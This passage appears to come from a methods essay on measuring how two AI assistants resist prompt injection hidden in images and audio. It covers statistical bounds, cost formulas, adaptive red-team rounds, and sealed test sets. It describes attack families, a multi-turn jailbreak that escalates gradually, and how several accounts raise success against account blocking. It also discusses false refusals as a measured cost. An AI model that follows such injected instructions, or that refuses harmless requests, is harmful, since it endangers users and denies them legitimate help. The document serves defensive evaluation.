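These are the illustrative results, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction written in a picture | 0 of 300: 0% (0–1.0) | 3 of 300: 1% (0.3–2.9) |
| Instruction spoken in a recording | 3 of 300: 1% (0.3–2.9) | 9 of 300: 3% (1.6–5.6) |
| Optimised picture | 6 of 300: 2% (0.9–4.3) | 12 of 300: 4% (2.3–6.9) |
| Recent voice clone | 9 of 300: 3% (1.6–5.6) | 18 of 300: 6% (3.8–9.3) |
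| Old voice clone (withheld) | 15 of 300: 5% (3.1–8.1) | 45 of 300: 15% (11.4–19.5) |
| Split instruction (withheld) | 12 of 300: 4% (2.3–6.9) | 30 of 300: 10% (7.1–13.9) |
| Harmful typed requests answered | 5 of 500: 1% (0.4–2.3) | 15 of 500: 3% (1.8–4.9) |
| Harmless requests refused | 60 of 1,000: 6% (4.7–7.6) | 20 of 1,000: 2% (1.3–3.1) |

Without the withheld families, model B's worst result would have been 6%. With them it is 15%.

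Except for the zero, these are Wilson intervals. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends them along with Bayesian intervals. The textbook interval estimates the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), so after no successes it would have zero width, implying complete certainty. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

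The intervals in the table are for a model's performance on all goals of the kind sampled. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes this from performance on the test's own items. The interval for the test's own items is narrower because it leaves out the uncertainty from which items the tester happened to pick. Two models may therefore differ clearly on the 300 goals in a test while the evidence that they differ on similar goals remains inconclusive.

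Both models faced the same goals, so the tester should compare them goal by goal. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for such paired comparisons. Suppose that 12 of the old voice clone goals succeeded against both models, 3 against A only and 33 against B only. The success rate against B is then 10 percentage points higher, with a paired 95% interval of 6.2 to 13.8. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated gives a wider interval of 5.3 to 14.7, and the tester would need about 59% more goals to narrow it to the paired width.

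The typed requests do need a model as a judge, because people can check every apparent success among 500 requests but not among many thousands. The pass mark has to allow for the judge's mistakes. If the company tolerates a true failure rate of 3%, and the judge catches 60% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, the pass mark is 2.3% of replies flagged. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turn this into a formal test. They estimate the judge's error rates from a small set with human labels, then lower the pass mark further to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates.

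### What no successes in 300 trials shows

Model A resisted all 300 goals with instructions written in pictures. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the upper 95% bound, set this to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.

A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A handy approximation is 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. (Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version that splits the 5% between both ends. It gives 1.2%.)

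Each trial here is a goal with ten attempts, so the bound doesn't apply to an attacker who makes a thousand attempts at a goal. It also holds only if the goals are independent. If the 300 goals had been 30 goals reworded ten ways each, and all the rewordings of a goal always succeeded or failed together, the bound would be 9.5%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 analysis by Messing which found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

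More importantly, the bound applies only to the kind of attack in the sample. Three hundred failed attempts with written instructions are no evidence about voice clones or future methods of hiding words in a picture.

Even a 1% failure rate can be serious in a popular product. If outsiders attacked the assistant's users 5,000 times a day, that rate would mean 50 unwanted messages daily. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast such failures from a test in which none occurs. They estimate each query's probability of producing a harmful output, which may be tiny but above zero. When transformed and plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries, the highest probabilities lie roughly on a straight line. The researchers fit this line to the ten most dangerous queries in the test and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast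 the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten.

That is accurate enough to decide whether a problem deserves attention, but not to certify a product. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test and that attackers don't adapt.

Developers with access to a model's internals can measure rare failures more directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful replies more often, then reweighting that version's replies to estimate how often the original would give harmful ones.

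In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event using only the model's replies. They break the event into steps. If 10% of prompts reach a first level of severity, 10% of those reach a second and 10% of those reach a third, the probability of reaching the third level is 0.1%. They tested this on overlong and repetitive replies, not on attacks. They also warn that the probabilities apply to the prompt distribution they constructed and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

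### One cost for three errors

The company can adapt the a-DCF, which adds up the costs of three errors in speaker verification. For the assistant, the errors are refusing a harmless request, complying with a harmful typed request, and complying with an attack carried by media:

cost = C_refuse · π_harmless · P_refuse + C_typed · π_typed · P_typed + C_media · π_media · P_media.

The symbols mean the same as in the a-DCF. For P_media, the plan uses the rate from the worst of the six families, since an attacker can choose which family to use. The highest of several noisy rates tends to be a little above the true rate, so the tester should repeat the worst family on fresh goals before relying on its rate.

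Suppose that 985 of every 1,000 cases are harmless requests, 10 are harmful typed requests and 5 are media attacks, where up to ten attempts at one goal make a single case. A false refusal costs 1 and an answer to a harmful typed request costs 10. The cost of a successful media attack depends on the customer. For a family that uses the assistant to arrange dinner it might be 20, and for a law firm 200. These are the costs per 1,000 cases:

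| Customer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 59.1 + 1.0 + 5.0 = 65.1 | 19.7 + 3.0 + 15.0 = 37.7 |
| Law firm | 59.1 + 1.0 + 50.0 = 110.1 | 19.7 + 3.0 + 150.0 = 172.7 |

The family should choose B and the law firm should choose A. The two models are equally good when a successful media attack is about 75 times as bad as a false refusal. Publishing this break-even ratio is more useful than publishing either total, because customers can decide whether a successful attack would be more or less than 75 times as bad for them.

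The break-even value is uncertain, though. It rises to 117 if B's true rate on old voice clones is 11.4%, the bottom of its interval. Using the average over the six families instead of the worst family raises it to 187. A customer who puts the cost at 100 would choose B on the average and A on the worst case, which is a good reason to settle on the formula before anyone sees the results.

### An adaptive round and a sealed set

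After the fixed test, attackers design attacks for each model. They know how the safeguards work, can query the assistant and get 100 new goals. Two teams work separately, with the same number of hours and queries for each model. Half of each team starts with A and half with B, so that practice doesn't favour one model.

Suppose the teams succeed on 18 of the 100 goals against A and 35 against B. With these rates, the cost formula gives a break-even value of 44 instead of 75, which makes A the better choice for more customers. The company should still publish the fixed and adaptive results separately, because only the fixed test gave both models identical inputs.

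An ordinary confidence interval for 18 out of 100 would account for the choice of goals but not the choice of attackers. Comparing the two teams gives some idea of how much the choice of attackers matters. Suppose that against A one team succeeded on 16 goals and the other on 7, with 5 in common. If each team's successes were a random sample of the goals that could be achieved, there would be about 16 × 7 / 5 = 22 such goals. The real number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to succeed on the easy ones.

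For later models, the tester keeps a sealed set with three batches of 300 goals per family, plus one family that nobody has used. The tester uses one batch on each new generation of models and then retires it. Keeping the set sealed is harder than it was for ASVspoof, because sending a test file to a commercial model puts a copy on the provider's servers, and the provider may train on it.

The company could ask the provider not to keep the files, or have an independent body run the test. NIST (2026) has started a programme, AITE, that tests volunteers' models on hidden data in a closed environment. Its first three tasks use vision-language models to analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. These tasks don't include attacks, but the same arrangement would suit a sealed set of attacks.

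### Where voice detection is a poor guide

The assistant either sends the message or doesn't, so the tester can measure only the actual cost, and the lesson about comparing it with the minimum cost can't be applied here. If the assistant has a filter with three levels of strictness, the company can run the whole test at each level. This triples the price of the test but gives three pairs of attack and refusal rates.

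Labels are a smaller problem, and the lesson about them only needs adapting. ASVspoof's organisers knew how they had made each file, but people may disagree about whether a request is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of "harmful" requests that included one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering one of the set's ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were harmless.

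The outbox log avoids this for media attacks. Several people should label each typed request before the test, and the tester should report the disputed ones separately. Suppose they disagree on 30 of the 500, and model B answered ten of these and model A one. Leaving them out lowers model B's rate from 3% to 1.1% and model A's from 1% to 0.9%, so most of the difference between the models disappears.

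A provider can replace a model overnight and keep its name, whereas a submitted ASVspoof score file never changes, so the company's results apply only to a dated version of the model. The company needs to rerun a small set of goals each week and decide in advance how much change it will accept. The provider will gradually learn these goals, so they can't come from the sealed set. Running the same goals on an open model that never changes helps the company tell a real update from a fault in the testing software.

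Scoring fixed files doesn't work for attacks that unfold over several turns, unless the attacker follows a script. In their review of spoken attacks, Feng and colleagues describe one that moves gradually from harmless to harmful requests, with a judge that guides the rewriting and backs up after a refusal. Each turn depends on the model's previous reply, so testers can't record the whole attack in advance. Feng and colleagues also cite benchmarks that insert a malicious instruction in the middle of an ordinary conversation or subject the model to sustained manipulation.

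For these attacks, each trial has to be a whole conversation, with a limit on its length. The harmless controls should also be long conversations. Otherwise, a model that starts refusing everyone after six turns will look safe.

Account blocking limits how many attempts an attacker can make from each account. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 20% chance of raising a flag, and the provider blocks an account after three flags. The chance of succeeding before the block is 1 − (0.20/0.21)³, or about 14%, compared with 63% for 100 attempts without blocking. With ten accounts, the chance rises to 77%. The tester should therefore count accounts as well as attempts, and check how hard it is to open a new account.

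Blocking accounts does much less against planted instructions, because the flagged account belongs to the victim. Blocking can also spoil the test, because if the provider quietly restricts the tester's account after a few attacks, later refusals will look like robustness. The tester therefore needs an account exempt from blocking and should measure blocking in a separate run.
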